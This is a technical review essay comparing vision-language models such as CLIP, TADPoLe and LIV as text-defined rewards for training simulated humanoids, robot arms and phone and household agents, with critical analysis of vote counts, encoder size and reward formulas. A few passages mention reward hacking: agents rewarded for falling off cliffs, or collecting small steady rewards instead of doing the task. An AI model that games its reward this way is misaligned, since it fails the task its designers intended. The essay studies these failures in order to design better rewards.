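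Luo and colleagues give the size of ViT-bigG-14 as about 1.3 billion parameters, roughly half its actual total. That number is closer to the size of ViT-g-14, which falls between the two largest models in the 2023 comparison. This is probably a mistake in the text, but if they did load the smaller model, their results are about an encoder that Rocamonde and colleagues never tried.

### Standing up

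The DeepMind Control Suite has a built-in reward for standing, which Luo and colleagues describe as a measure of how straight the robot's spine is. They trained agents on several rewards and scored every agent with the built-in one. Over five seeds, the agent trained with CLIP earned 247 on average, with a standard deviation of 17. An agent trained directly on the built-in reward earned 288, so the CLIP agent reached 86% of that score with a reward defined by one sentence. TADPoLe earned 254, which is too close to 247 to show which method is better.

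This is better evidence than the 100% for standing in 2023, when the robot almost certainly began on its feet and had to stay up for only 50 steps. Here the robot had to learn to stand. Two other rewards that Luo and colleagues tested produced scores of only about 11, and in a TADPoLe run for a standing pose, the robot did not get up until 1.5 million steps into a 2-million-step run. The score also comes from a formula and covers all five seeds, so it can't be explained by a lenient judge or a lucky run.

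### One vote between a pass and a fail

The lotus position, the splits and kneeling have no built-in reward. For these poses, 25 people recruited through the online platform Prolific watched a video of each trained robot and said whether it matched the sentence well enough. Luo and colleagues counted a pose as learned if more than half said yes.

| Pose | CLIP, ViT-bigG-14 | TADPoLe | LIV | Text2Reward |
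|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus position | 52% | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Splits | 64% | 84% | 88% | 0% |
| Kneeling | 48% | 64% | 4% | 0% |

LIV is a modified CLIP model with a much smaller image encoder. Text2Reward uses a language model, here GPT-3.5, to write a reward formula as code, and it does not use images.

Of the 25 raters, 13 (52%) approved of CLIP's lotus position and 12 (48%) of its kneeling, so one vote separates the tick from the cross in the paper's main table. If every rater had tossed a coin, a pose would have received 13 or more votes half the time. The usual 95% intervals for approval in the wider population are about 34% to 70% for the lotus position and 30% to 67% for kneeling. These results suggest that people were split on both videos. They don't support the conclusion that CLIP can teach the lotus position but not kneeling.

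Using 25 raters avoids relying on one author's judgement, but they all watched the same video of the same policy, so their votes don't show how another seed would have turned out. Luo and colleagues report several seeds for standing, but not for the poses that people judged.

The 48% for kneeling and the 100% in the original study measure different things. Rocamonde and colleagues reported the share of episodes in which their best policy met a criterion, whereas 48% is the share of people who accepted one video from the end of one run. A method that works in one run out of two could easily produce both results. The 2024 procedure gives a more realistic picture of what a single run is likely to produce, because nobody picked the policy.

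The original test and the repeat also used different standards for kneeling. Luo and colleagues report that the robot trained with TADPoLe at first knelt on all fours and ended up kneeling on one knee. Sixteen raters accepted that video, more than accepted any other kneeling robot in the repeat, but it would have failed the original test because the 2023 criterion required both knees on the floor. Without a written criterion, some raters may have wanted two knees and others one, which could by itself divide the vote.

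### A reward from an image generator

TADPoLe gets its reward from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates pictures from text. Diffusion models learn by removing noise. During training, the program adds random noise to a picture and the model predicts what was added, with the caption as a hint. To score a robot's pose, Luo and colleagues use the same ability without generating anything:

1. After each action, the simulator renders a frame.
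2. The program draws random noise ε and mixes it into the frame, at a medium strength that leaves the rough shapes visible.
3. The diffusion model predicts the noise twice, once without any text (û) and once with the task sentence (ĉ).
4. The alignment term is the squared distance between the two predictions, ‖ĉ − û‖². It is large when the sentence changes what the model predicts.
5. The reconstruction term is ‖û − ε‖² − ‖ĉ − ε‖². It is positive when the sentence brings the prediction closer to the noise that was really added.
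6. The reward is symlog(2000 · alignment) + symlog(200 · reconstruction), where symlog(x) is ln(1 + x) for positive x and −ln(1 − x) for negative x. This compresses large values.

The idea behind the alignment term is that a model that can detect a kneeling figure through the noise will use the word "kneeling" to sharpen it. The word should make less difference if the frame shows no kneeling figure. The noise level has to be moderate, because the text makes little difference when there is very little noise, and the figure can't be recognised when there is too much.

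An example with invented numbers shows what each term does. Suppose the true noise is (1, 0) and the prediction without text is (0.97, 0.01).

| Prediction with text | Effect of the sentence | Alignment | Reconstruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | Improves the prediction | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.74 |
| (0.975, 0.01) | Changes little | 0.000025 | 0.000275 | 0.10 |
| (0.95, 0.01) | Makes it worse | 0.0004 | −0.0016 | 0.31 |

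The alignment term ignores the direction of the change, so it can't distinguish the top row from the bottom one. The reconstruction term can, but it has a tenth of the weight, so a sentence that misleads the model still scores higher here than one that hardly affects it.

Luo and colleagues chose TADPoLe's two weights by how well this humanoid stood and walked. When the weights were swapped, its walking score fell from 226 to 3. TADPoLe was therefore tuned on the robot used in the comparison, while the CLIP reward, which has no such weights, was used without tuning. TADPoLe also draws new noise at every step, so the same frame can earn different rewards. Luo and colleagues list the resulting variation between runs as a limitation.

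TADPoLe received more votes than CLIP on all three poses, for a total of 52 out of a possible 75 compared with CLIP's 41. The lead on each pose was between two and five votes and could come from the particular run. A separate question asked which of two videos looked more natural, and 62.5% chose TADPoLe's for the lotus position and the splits, and 70.8% for kneeling.

The gap was much larger for a simulated dog. Only 16% of raters accepted the dog trained to stand with the CLIP reward, compared with 84% for TADPoLe. CLIP also did badly on twelve tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, where the agent also received a signal for completing the task. With that signal alone, the agent succeeded in 51% of attempts on average. Adding the CLIP reward lowered this to 21%, and adding TADPoLe lowered it to 42%. So a reward that works for standing can reduce success on other tasks, even with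 what the team reports as the best CLIP model.

### Hands on hips, in pictures only

Luo and colleagues also trained their humanoid with the sentence "a person standing with hands on hips", a pose similar to one that had a 64% success rate in the 2023 study. Their pictures show the robot learning to stand first, then placing its hands on its hips by the end of training. The project page for *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* has videos of this pose and of the robot with its hands above its head.

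Luo and colleagues report no votes or scores for either pose, and no attempt with the CLIP reward. The pictures show that a reward from a single sentence can get a humanoid's hands to its hips at least once, but not that a diffusion model is better at this than CLIP, because the robot and the learning algorithm changed too. Luo and colleagues also warn that TADPoLe may respond mainly to the noun in a sentence and neglect the details, in which case the agent may not move at all. This resembles the suspected reason for CLIP's failures with arms.

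### A small encoder and the splits

The most surprising result in the vote is LIV's 88% for the splits (22 of 25 raters), which is higher than for either ViT-bigG-14 or TADPoLe. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) built its model from the CLIP version with a ResNet-50 image encoder. This is the RN50 design, the smallest of the models with which the 2023 humanoid failed to kneel.

LIV, however, starts from CLIP's weights and was trained further by Ma and colleagues on videos with captions. Part of the new training is CLIP's original task of matching images to captions, using the last frame of each video. Another part teaches the image encoder to place earlier frames closer to the last frame as the video progresses. The similarity between a frame and a goal should then rise steadily as somebody approaches the goal, which is useful in a reward.

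The two teams disagree about which videos these were. Luo and colleagues describe the model they used as fine-tuned on robot demonstrations. In the code repository for LIV, Ma and colleagues state that they trained the released model on EpicKitchen, 20 million frames of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint while working in their kitchens. Presumably none of this footage shows a person doing the splits. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned other versions on robot videos, but they released the kitchen model for general use.

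Rocamonde and colleagues extended their claim that only the largest encoder works to the splits without testing it on that pose. For the splits, LIV is a direct counterexample to the idea that the image encoder has to be large. Chance or lenient raters are unlikely to explain LIV's result, since none of the same raters accepted Text2Reward's attempt at the splits. The splits may also be the easiest of the three poses to reward because their outline is distinctive.

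The kneeling result supports the opposite conclusion. LIV got one vote, and its standing score was 11 out of a possible total of about 300. This agrees with RN50's 0% in the original study, which used a different robot and algorithm.

LIV's extra training makes both conclusions less certain. The humanoid may have learned the splits only because LIV's rewards rise more smoothly than those of ordinary CLIP. In that case, better training made up for a small encoder, and the original RN50 would still fail. The failure at kneeling may have come from the kitchen videos rather than the encoder's size, since training on them could have weakened what CLIP knew about whole bodies. Training the same humanoid with the original RN50 on all four sentences would separate these explanations. For now, the results suggest that the size an encoder needs depends on the pose and on how the encoder was trained.

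### Bowing, sitting and balancing

*GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the CLIP reward on a pose outside the original eight, a right-angle bow, with a different humanoid in another simulator. Thirty people rated how well the robot completed the task on a scale from 0 to 10. The CLIP-trained robot scored 1.7 with the original textures and 3.5 with improved ones. This independently supports the finding that the robot's appearance matters, but even the better score is low.

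The paper's method, GROVE, scored 6.3 with the original textures and trained in 47 minutes instead of 411. GROVE adds a formula, written by a language model, that can use the exact positions of the robot's joints, so the comparison shows the value of that extra information more than any fault in how CLIP processes images.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues rendered human poses realistically from five angles, passed the pictures through ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP encoders, and averaged the embeddings. They then trained a two-layer network to predict this average from the joint angles, so reinforcement learning required no rendering. With this reward alone, a humanoid scored 6.8 out of 10 on five instructions, including conducting an orchestra and bending into the shape of a C. A small encoder can evidently provide a useful reward, but the conditions here were very favorable.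 The robot's controller had already learned to move from recordings of people, so the reward was needed only to select among humanlike movements.

A more mixed result comes from *MVR*, in which Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, the second-largest encoder of the 2023 comparison. They added the CLIP reward to each task's ordinary reward instead of replacing it, and they trained a separate network to estimate the CLIP scores between occasional renderings. It is a relative of the original experiment rather than a repeat. These are the average returns over three seeds, out of a maximum of 1,000:

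| Task | Ordinary reward alone | With CLIP reward added | Needed for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 577 | 729 | 800 |
| Sitting, easier version | 822 | 294 | 750 |
| Sitting, harder version | 512 | 323 | 750 |
| Balancing, easier version | 257 | 654 | 800 |
| Balancing, harder version | 92 | 107 | 800 |

None of the five tasks reached the success threshold with the CLIP reward. The reward seems to have helped with standing and the easier balancing task, although results varied widely between seeds. It clearly hurt the easier sitting task, which the robot could do without the CLIP reward. One possible reason is that the camera can't easily show how far the robot is from the chair. Luo and colleagues found that side views worked better than front or back views when they tested their own video-based reward on the harder sitting task.

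They also compared versions of the video model behind that reward with 428 million and 150 million parameters. The larger model did better on three of four humanoid tasks, which they take as confirmation that scale helps. For standing, the larger model averaged 919 and the smaller 918. For running, they averaged 749 and 517, but the smaller model's returns had a standard deviation of 383 over three seeds, so a single bad run could account for most of that difference.

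## Scoring 256 poses with five large encoders

In the experiments so far, the robot had to discover a pose and learn to hold it in the same training run. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024) separate these steps. Their system picks a stored pose by its score, and then a general policy, trained to reach many poses, moves the robot into it.

The researchers added feet to the 2023 humanoid and put a blue cube next to it. ChatGPT drafted the 256 descriptions after seeing 30 examples, and the researchers removed duplicates and edited about a tenth by hand. The descriptions range from "standing up" to "standing up in Usain Bolt's celebration pose". Thirty-six require the cube, 32 might benefit from it, and the other 188 don't involve it.

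Cachet and colleagues matched poses with sentences using EVA02-E-14+, a five-billion-parameter CLIP model from Sun and colleagues. They chose it partly because earlier work, including the 2023 humanoid study, suggested that larger models give better rewards, so they assumed that size helps rather than testing it. The model is about twice as large as one Rocamonde and colleagues had already used, although Cachet and colleagues call it an order of magnitude larger than those in earlier studies of such rewards. They also scored the chosen poses with four other large encoders as a check, but didn't use these encoders to choose poses or train a robot.

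### Choosing a pose, then moving into it

The system works in four steps:

1. Collect 2.5 million poses. Each is a list of 31 numbers for the height and orientation of the torso, the joint angles, and the position and orientation of the cube.
2. Render each pose from the front and from 45 degrees to either side, encode the three pictures, and average their embeddings.
3. For a new sentence, compute the text embedding and pick the stored pose with the highest score. This takes about 28 milliseconds.
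4. Give the chosen pose to the general policy as its goal.

The reward for training the general policy is

‖q − g‖ − ‖q′ − g‖

where g is the goal and q and q′ are the robot's poses before and after an action. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and no sentence or picture enters the calculation.

The search can only find poses that are in the collection, and a robot that moves at random rarely gets into a yoga pose. The team therefore started with 500,000 poses from random movements and repeatedly adjusted batches of them to make their embeddings less alike. The best matches in this varied collection scored 0.626 on average, compared with 0.613 for an equally large collection from random movements. The other four encoders also gave the varied collection higher scores.

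Training the general policy took 149 hours. Training a policy for a single description took 35 minutes, so training 256 of them would also take about 149 hours. The general policy saves time only on further descriptions, because it needs no new training for them.

### Was it the choice or the control?

This split lets a person check the chosen pose before the robot moves. If the pose doesn't fit the sentence, the problem is in the encoder or the collection. If it fits but the robot doesn't reach it, either the problem is control or the pose is physically impossible for the robot.

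Cachet and colleagues examined the ten tasks in which the robot's best frame fell furthest below the score of its goal:

- In three tasks, including a plank, the robot roughly reached the pose, but the cube was still in the picture. The sentences didn't mention the cube, yet its presence lowered the score substantially.
- In two, the robot lay down in front of the cube when it should have been behind it, and could not shuffle around it in time.
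- In two, the encoder had apparently taken the horizon for something to sit or lie on. The chosen poses floated in the air, and the robot jumped to get near them.
- In three, the goal required handling the cube. For a weightlifter and an archer, the encoder seems to have accepted the cube as a kettlebell and a quiver. For "holding a blue box with its arms", the goal was reasonable, but the robot had not learned to hold a box.

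The encoder contributed to several failures that at first look like poor control. The list also leaves out cases where the encoder chooses a wrong pose and the robot reaches it exactly. The two scores then match, so only a person looking at the picture would notice the error.

The team compared their goal-based system with a single policy that takes the description as input. They trained this policy on half of the descriptions and tested it on the other half. The goal-based system reached a higher best score on 210 of the 256 tasks. It beat policies trained for one description each, as in 2023, on only 102 tasks. But the chosen goals averaged 0.632 by the team's fast approximate scores, while the best frames of the single-description policies averaged 0.620. Searching a collection therefore found higher-scoring poses than reinforcement learning did, although some of them may be impossible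 to reach.

These are all model scores, not human judgements, and the encoder that scored the robots also selected their goals. The "best score" counts only one frame per episode. On average, the goal-based robots' scores rose sharply between steps 85 and 95 of 100, perhaps because they stayed in a stable position and moved into a difficult pose only near the end. Rocamonde and colleagues required about 50 steps in the pose, so a robot that reached it this late would have failed their test.

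### Paying for improvement

Cachet and colleagues also changed the reward for the policies trained on text. Where the 2023 agent received the score S of each frame, theirs received the change in score from one frame to the next. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted changes add up to

γᵀ⁻¹ S_T − S₀ + (1 − γ)(S₁ + γS₂ + … + γᵀ⁻² S_T₋₁)

The team used a discount factor of 0.999. Over 100 steps, this gives the final frame 91% of the weight, and the other frames the agent can influence share the remaining 9%. The 2023 settings put most of the weight on the first twenty frames.

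In a direct comparison, agents rewarded for the score itself did better between steps 8 and 38, while those rewarded for the change in score did better after step 40 and ended higher. Rewarding the change is a better fit for a task such as stacking blocks, where only the final arrangement matters. When the task is to hold a pose, it gives the agent little reason to reach the pose early.

### Poses that only look right from the front

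The 2023 humanoid learned to kneel with one fixed camera. To test how much a single view can mislead, Cachet and colleagues chose one set of poses using only the front view and another using all three views. All five encoders then scored both sets from several angles. These are the averages over the 256 descriptions:

| Encoder | Chosen from front: front score | Chosen from front: left score | Chosen from three views: front score | Chosen from three views: left score |
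|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-E-14+ | 0.626 | 0.584 | 0.615 | 0.610 |
| EVA02-E-14 | 0.350 | 0.316 | 0.344 | 0.339 |
| ViT-H-14 (DFN data) | 0.410 | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.400 |
| ViT-H-14 (MetaCLIP data) | 0.420 | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.417 |
| ViT-bigG-14 (DataComp data) | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.277 | 0.272 |

With EVA02-E-14+, the poses chosen from the front score 0.042 lower when the camera moves to the left, a drop more than three times the varied collection's gain. The poses chosen from three views drop by only 0.004, so the left view alone doesn't explain the larger drop. They also score higher (0.614 compared with 0.605) from an angle halfway between two cameras, which wasn't used to choose them.

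Scores in different rows can't be compared because each encoder has its own scale. EVA02-E-14+ gives the same pictures more than twice the score that ViT-bigG-14 does, but the higher number doesn't mean a better match. A score of 0.6 is not mediocre for EVA02-E-14+, since photographs of real people in the tree pose, a yoga position, all scored below 0.62 with a sentence describing them.

Cachet and colleagues identify three reasons why a high score from the front can be wrong. First, the body can hide a limb. In the pose chosen for "downward-facing dog", only the side views showed that the right leg was behind the body. The headstand chosen from the front was also misleading, apparently for the same reason. Second, distance is unclear in a single picture. For "holding a blue box", the robot and the cube looked close together from the front but were far apart. Third, a pose can look balanced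 when it isn't. The chosen "warrior" yoga pose and boxing guard looked convincing from the front, but the side views showed that the robot would fall over.

Using three views reduced all three problems. The method does not check for balance, but a toppling body probably looks wrong from at least one side. However, all three cameras were at the same height, so they could not correct the mistake with the horizon. Cachet and colleagues suggest adding views from other heights.

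Later studies also found large differences between viewpoints. *RMTL* (2026) scored one moment of a robot-arm task from six cameras, got substantially different scores, and used the average as the reward. In *MVR*, Luo and colleagues found that going from one view to four added almost 100 points, out of a possible 1,000, on three of the four humanoid tasks they tested. More cameras protect against a bad angle, but a single well-chosen camera can do better. For running, one camera behind the robot averaged 875, while a random mix of views averaged 749.

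### Scores that jump between near-identical poses

Cachet and colleagues gradually moved the robot's joints from a pose with the right hand raised to one with the left hand raised, and computed the score at closely spaced points in between. The score rose and fell at least seven times over a stretch in which no joint turned by as much as one degree, a difference a person would hardly see.

The jumps are small, probably a little under 0.009 for EVA02-E-14+. They have little effect on an average over 256 tasks, but they make a difference of 0.005 between two individual poses almost meaningless. They are also a problem for an agent rewarded for the change in score, because a tiny movement can raise or lower its reward at random.

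A search for the highest score will tend to favour poses that happen to lie on one of these peaks. The team's results contain a sign of this. To improve the stored poses, they took the 256 best matches for each sentence and adjusted the joints in small steps towards a higher score. In one version of the system, EVA02-E-14+ then picked the winner. The table shows how much each step added to the average score, calculated from their results:

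| Encoder | Added by adjusting the joints | Added when EVA02-E-14+ picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-E-14+ | 0.0024 | 0.0054 |
| EVA02-E-14 | 0.0022 | 0.0036 |
| ViT-H-14 (DFN data) | 0.0037 | 0.0005 |
| ViT-H-14 (MetaCLIP data) | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| ViT-bigG-14 (DataComp data) | 0.0024 | 0.0005 |

The two numbers within a row can be compared because they are on the same scale. The final choice raised scores more than the adjustment did under EVA02-E-14+ and its close relative, but less under the other three encoders. Much of the gain from the final choice therefore seems to reflect the biases of the encoder used to make it. This is a reason to have a different encoder, or preferably a person, check the results.

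### A small network in place of a large encoder

A five-billion-parameter model is too slow to score every frame of a long training run, so Cachet and colleagues trained a network with about 5 million parameters to imitate it, a method called distillation. The distilled model takes the 31 numbers that describe a pose and predicts the average embedding of the three views, so it requires no rendering.

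The original model takes 21.1 seconds to process 256 poses from three angles. The distilled model takes about half a millisecond, roughly 40,000 times faster. The policy that takes sentences as input trained for 400 million steps in 30 hours. With the original encoder and three views, computing the rewards alone would have taken about 9,000 hours, or more than a year.

At the same speed, a run of 10 million steps, the length used in 2023, would take about 76 hours on one GPU with a single camera and about 230 hours with three. Building the varied collection, including all the encoding, took 64 hours. Distillation can therefore save more time than it takes within a single run, and the distilled model works for any sentence. But the model is tied to one robot, one set of colours and one arrangement of cameras, and changing any of them means encoding the poses again.

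The distilled scores are also smoother, because a small network can't reproduce every tiny fluctuation. This helps when adjusting poses step by step, since the slope of the score then points in a useful direction. However, the distilled model has a typical error of 0.009, so it may also smooth away small differences that are real. It also can't correct errors that the original makes consistently on a pose.

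Cui and colleagues got a similar result in GROVE when they replaced the encoder with the small network. Training time fell from 59 to 16 minutes, and the human rating for task completion rose from 6.1 to 6.8. The encoder had scored the simulator's own images, while the network had learned from more realistic ones, so the higher rating may come from the more realistic images and not from the smoothing.

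### Left, right and the cube

Cachet and colleagues also compared the scores for two sentences, one with "left hand in the air" and one with "right hand in the air", as the robot went from raising one hand to raising the other. The scores rose and fell together, both in simulation and on frames from a real video, so the simulator's graphics were not the cause. The team attributes this to the text encoder, which gives the two sentences embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9978.

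They conclude that the two scores must be almost identical for any picture. This is slightly too strong. For vectors of length 1, the distance between the two text embeddings is

√(2 − 2 · 0.9978) ≈ 0.066

and the scores for one picture can differ by up to that amount, which is more than the loss from moving the camera to the side. The difference reaches that size only if the picture's embedding points exactly along the line between the two sentences. The comparison with real and simulated pictures is better evidence that the encoder hardly separates left from right in practice.

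Cachet and colleagues consider relations between the body and the cube another weakness of current encoders. They write that on many of the 36 tasks that require the cube, neither the goal-based system nor the policy trained on text did anything that would satisfy a human observer. They don't measure how often the encoder caused these failures, and poor control clearly contributed. For example, the encoder could recognise a lifted box, and policies trained only for that task learned to lift it, but the more general policies never did.

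### One leg, hands on hips and crossed arms

The 256 descriptions include all three poses that the 2023 robot failed to learn properly, some in several versions, such as "standing like a captain, with hands akimbo". None of these poses is among the ten tasks with the largest gap between goal and result, so by the score, the robot came closer to its goals for them than for the plank or the box. This doesn't show that the goals were right. The paper's appendix has front-view pictures of the chosen and reached poses, but no human ratings of them.

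The best evidence is for standing on one leg, which the tree pose requires. Cachet and colleagues show the 21 stored poses that scored highest for this description, pair four of them with photographs of people, and call them all clear examples of the pose. So EVA02-E-14+ can pick out a one-legged stance from 2.5 million poses, at least when the description names a familiar yoga position. Its ranking within the top 21 was less reliable. The team notes that people often prefer one of the poses with a significantly lower score to the top-scoring one.

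## Encoder size in household and phone tasks

Cachet and colleagues chose a very large encoder because they assumed that size helps. A team at Google DeepMind had tested that assumption on very different tasks two months after the humanoid study. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents with rewards from four CLIP models, the largest about seven times the size of the smallest.

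The first environment, Playhouse, is a simulated home that the agent sees from a first-person view. The agent is instructed to go near an object, lift it, or put it next to another object (for example, "lift a blue mug"). In the second, AndroidEnv, the agent opens an app on an emulated phone by swiping, touching and typing. One version of the task has ten common apps, such as Gmail and Chrome, and a harder version adds fifty less familiar ones.

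Each humanoid policy learned one task, described by one sentence. In the household and phone tasks, a single policy receives a new text goal in each episode. Both simulators can check whether the agent has reached its goal, so, unlike in the humanoid study, nobody had to watch and rate the agents. The team used this true reward only for evaluation, on goals left out of training.

### A reward of 0 or 1

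The DeepMind reward doesn't use the cosine similarity directly. It compares how well the frame fits the agent's goal with how well it fits other goals. Let s be the similarity between the frame and the goal, and let sᵢ run over the similarities to the goal and all its rivals. Then

p = exp(s / τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ)

This formula, called a softmax, turns similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. It is the same fraction as in CLIP's training loss, with goals in place of captions, and τ is again the temperature. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first reward of 1 or when time runs out.

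Suppose there are three rivals, all equally similar to the frame, and the temperature is 0.01. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s/τ) gives

p = 1 / (1 + 3 exp(−lead / 0.01))

where the lead is the goal's similarity minus a rival's. These are two invented frames with a threshold of 0.5:

| Similarity to the goal | Similarity to each rival | Lead | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
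| 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0 |

The plain cosine would give the second frame a higher reward. But that frame resembles all four goals almost equally, perhaps because of lighting or picture style, and the softmax cancels the similarity common to all four. Rocamonde and colleagues' goal-baseline regularization addresses the same kind of noise with one neutral sentence instead of several competing goals.

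More rivals make the test stricter. With a threshold of 0.5 and n equally similar rivals, the lead has to exceed τ ln n, which is 0.011 for three rivals. If all 59 other apps in the harder phone task served as rivals, the lead would have to exceed 0.041, and the first frame in the table would no longer earn a reward.

The choice of rivals also matters. Suppose the goal is "lift a blue mug" and the mug is still on the table. The frame might have a similarity of 0.26 to the goal and 0.20 to each of three rival goals about other objects. The probability is 0.99, and the agent gets its reward without lifting anything. Adding "go near a blue mug" as a fourth rival, also at 0.26, lowers the probability to just under 0.5. Baumli and colleagues drew the rivals at random from the list of tasks and kept them fixed during training, so that the same frame always earned the same reward. A random draw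 from a long list may easily miss the rival that matters most.

The method needs a list of other goals as well as the task sentence. The list was easy to provide in Playhouse and AndroidEnv, where the team already knew which goals an agent could achieve. They suggest that a language model could write the other goals for a new environment, but they didn't test this.

### From 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters

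Two of the four models use NFNets, which are convolutional networks like RN50, and have 0.2 and 0.8 billion parameters. The other two use Swin, a type of vision transformer, and have 0.8 and 1.4 billion. All four have the same type of text encoder.

The team first applied each model's reward to a fixed set of stored Playhouse episodes and compared it with the true reward. They measured precision, the share of rewards that the agent deserved, and recall, the share of real successes that earned a reward. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so each model has a precision-recall curve. Increasing model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the curves.

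The graph in Baumli and colleagues' paper covers precision only up to 0.30 and recall only up to 0.25. A reward with such low precision on stored episodes can still be useful for training an agent, because precision depends heavily on how common success is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stored episodes are successes, and the model rewards 10 of them along with 30 failures. Precision is 0.25 and recall is 0.20. If the agent later succeeds in half of its episodes and the model makes errors at the same rates, precision rises to 0.86. The reward remains useful provided that the agent doesn't learn to seek out the frames on which the encoder is wrong. The team saw no such reward hacking within their training budget.

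They then trained agents in Playhouse with each model's reward for up to 150 million frames. The more accurate rewards also produced agents that scored higher on the true reward for held-out goals. Accuracy on stored data predicted training results better here than EPIC distance had for the humanoid.

The smallest and largest models also differ in architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing models within each family would isolate it better, and comparing the two models with 0.8 billion parameters could show how much architecture matters at a fixed size. The paper plots all four models but discusses only the overall trend. It also doesn't describe the models' training data or state how many seeds the team used, so the evidence that these larger models gave better rewards is stronger than the evidence that size was the reason.

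A more recent comparison had the opposite result. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) replaced a CLIP model of 151 million parameters with one of 428 million in FormulaOne-L2, a task in which the agent must also keep a safety cost below a limit. The average return fell from 31.8 to 16.1, and the average cost rose from 22.5 to 26.9, above the limit of 25. The returns include the reward derived from the encoder, so part of the drop may come from a change in scoring. The smaller model's returns also had a standard deviation of 12.2 over five seeds, and the larger model was run with only three. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect a larger encoder to help on every task.

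### Why there was no sudden jump

All four DeepMind models are smaller than ViT-bigG-14, the only encoder whose rewards trained the humanoid to kneel. The paper also describes a trend with size instead of a jump from 0% to 100%. An encoder evidently doesn't have to be as large as ViT-bigG-14 to train an agent to find objects or open apps. Several differences between the experiments could explain why.

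The simplest explanation for the difference between the two studies is averaging. The kneeling result is a success rate for one pose, while the Playhouse results are averages over many goals. Suppose that every goal has its own minimum encoder size, below which the agent never learns it and above which it always does. If the smallest model is good enough for three goals in ten, the middle ones for five and the largest for seven, the average return rises smoothly from 0.3 to 0.7, even though each goal has a sharp jump. The two studies would then agree. The paper doesn't break down the Playhouse returns by goal, which would test this.

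These tasks also suit CLIP better than humanoid poses do. Captions mention mugs, lamps and helicopters far more often than they describe the position of limbs, and an open app usually fills the screen with a distinctive layout. Finding an object mostly requires recognising it, which even small CLIP models do fairly well. Lifting and placing depend more on spatial relations, so they might need larger encoders, but the size test covers Playhouse as a whole and doesn't show whether they do.

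The softmax may also help, because it makes the reward a classification problem similar to the one CLIP was trained on, whereas the humanoid's reward depends on comparing many pictures with one sentence.

The two rewards also fail in different ways. With the plain cosine, one wrong pose that scores slightly above kneeling can ruin the whole run. With a threshold, all frames above it earn the same reward of 1, so the agent tends to go for whichever it can reach soonest. A wrong frame then does no harm if it is harder to reach than the real goal. If it is easier to reach, as when the agent only has to approach a mug, the agent may still learn the wrong behaviour.

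Averaging seems the most likely reason for the smooth trend, since it would have this effect with any reward. It can't explain why smaller encoders were good enough for many of the goals, which probably has more to do with the choice of tasks.

### The case for a threshold

An episode that ends at the first reward is very sensitive to false positives, meaning rewards for frames in which the agent hasn't reached its goal. Suppose that the encoder wrongly rewards 1% of frames, independently of one another. Over 100 frames, the chance of at least one false reward is

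1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real errors cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance would be lower. The calculation still shows why the threshold should be strict.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that false positives harm learning more than missed successes do. They started with a perfect reward for subgoals in a game and damaged it either by removing some of the rewards or by adding small one-off rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations. The added rewards lowered the agent's final score more. With rewards from real VLMs, agents in the game Montezuma's Revenge collected reward even for falling off cliffs.

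Huang and colleagues' remedy resembles the DeepMind reward. The agent receives 1 the first time the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and nothing more for that instruction. Across three games and two reward models, this raised scores by an average of 36.5% compared with continuous similarity rewards. Nearly all of the gain came from one game, Minigrid, where scores rose by 151% with one reward model and 53% with the other. In Montezuma's Revenge, they changed by −3.5% and +0.6%. The researchers had also trained their encoders further on expert play, so the rewards were not zero-shot.

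Newer work on robot arms uses thresholds for the same reason. According to *MARVL*, irrelevant actions often earn small but steady similarity rewards, which an agent can accumulate instead of doing the task. The system estimates this background level from the first 10,000 steps and suppresses scores below it. *VLAW* (2026) asks a fine-tuned VLM whether a video shows a success and counts it as one only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. In a check against 40 hand-labelled videos, accepting every "yes" had produced considerably more false positives.

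A threshold can prevent an agent from learning a task like kneeling. A robot that moves at random may never kneel, and an agent that has only received zeros has nothing to learn from. The plain cosine can avoid this by rewarding partial success. This is less of a problem in Playhouse, where an agent that wanders around will sometimes end up near the right object by accident.

Rivals could be useful for kneeling even without a threshold. In the earlier invented example, a squat scored 0.30 with the kneeling sentence and real kneeling scored only 0.28, so the robot learned to squat. If "a humanoid robot squatting" is added as a rival and scores 0.32 with the squat and 0.25 with the kneeling frame, then at a temperature of 0.01 the probability of the kneeling goal is 0.12 for the squat and 0.95 for real kneeling. Using that probability as the reward would correct the error with the same encoder.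 Neither Rocamonde and colleagues nor the DeepMind team report such an experiment. Training the humanoid with ViT-H-14 and a few rival poses would show whether kneeling needs a larger model or just a better way of using the scores.

### "Open Gmail" or a screenshot of Gmail

The DeepMind team also tested how the wording of the goal affects the agent. They trained agents to open apps using four templates, with the name of the app in the gap:

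- "Open [app]"
- "Open the [app] app"
- "Screenshot of [app]"
- "Screenshot of [app] on Android"

The more descriptive and specific templates worked better, and the team reports that the choice of template significantly affected the true reward. They reason that captions describe what a picture shows, so a description of the finished state is more useful than a command. This fits the humanoid study, where "a humanoid robot kneeling" reads like a caption and worked at the first attempt. The household instructions quoted in the paper, such as "lift a blue mug", are commands. The team reports the wording test only for the phone, so descriptions such as "a blue mug held in the air" might also have improved the household results, perhaps most for the small encoders.

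Choosing the best template was easy because the simulator supplied a true reward. Without one, finding a good wording would again depend on human ratings.

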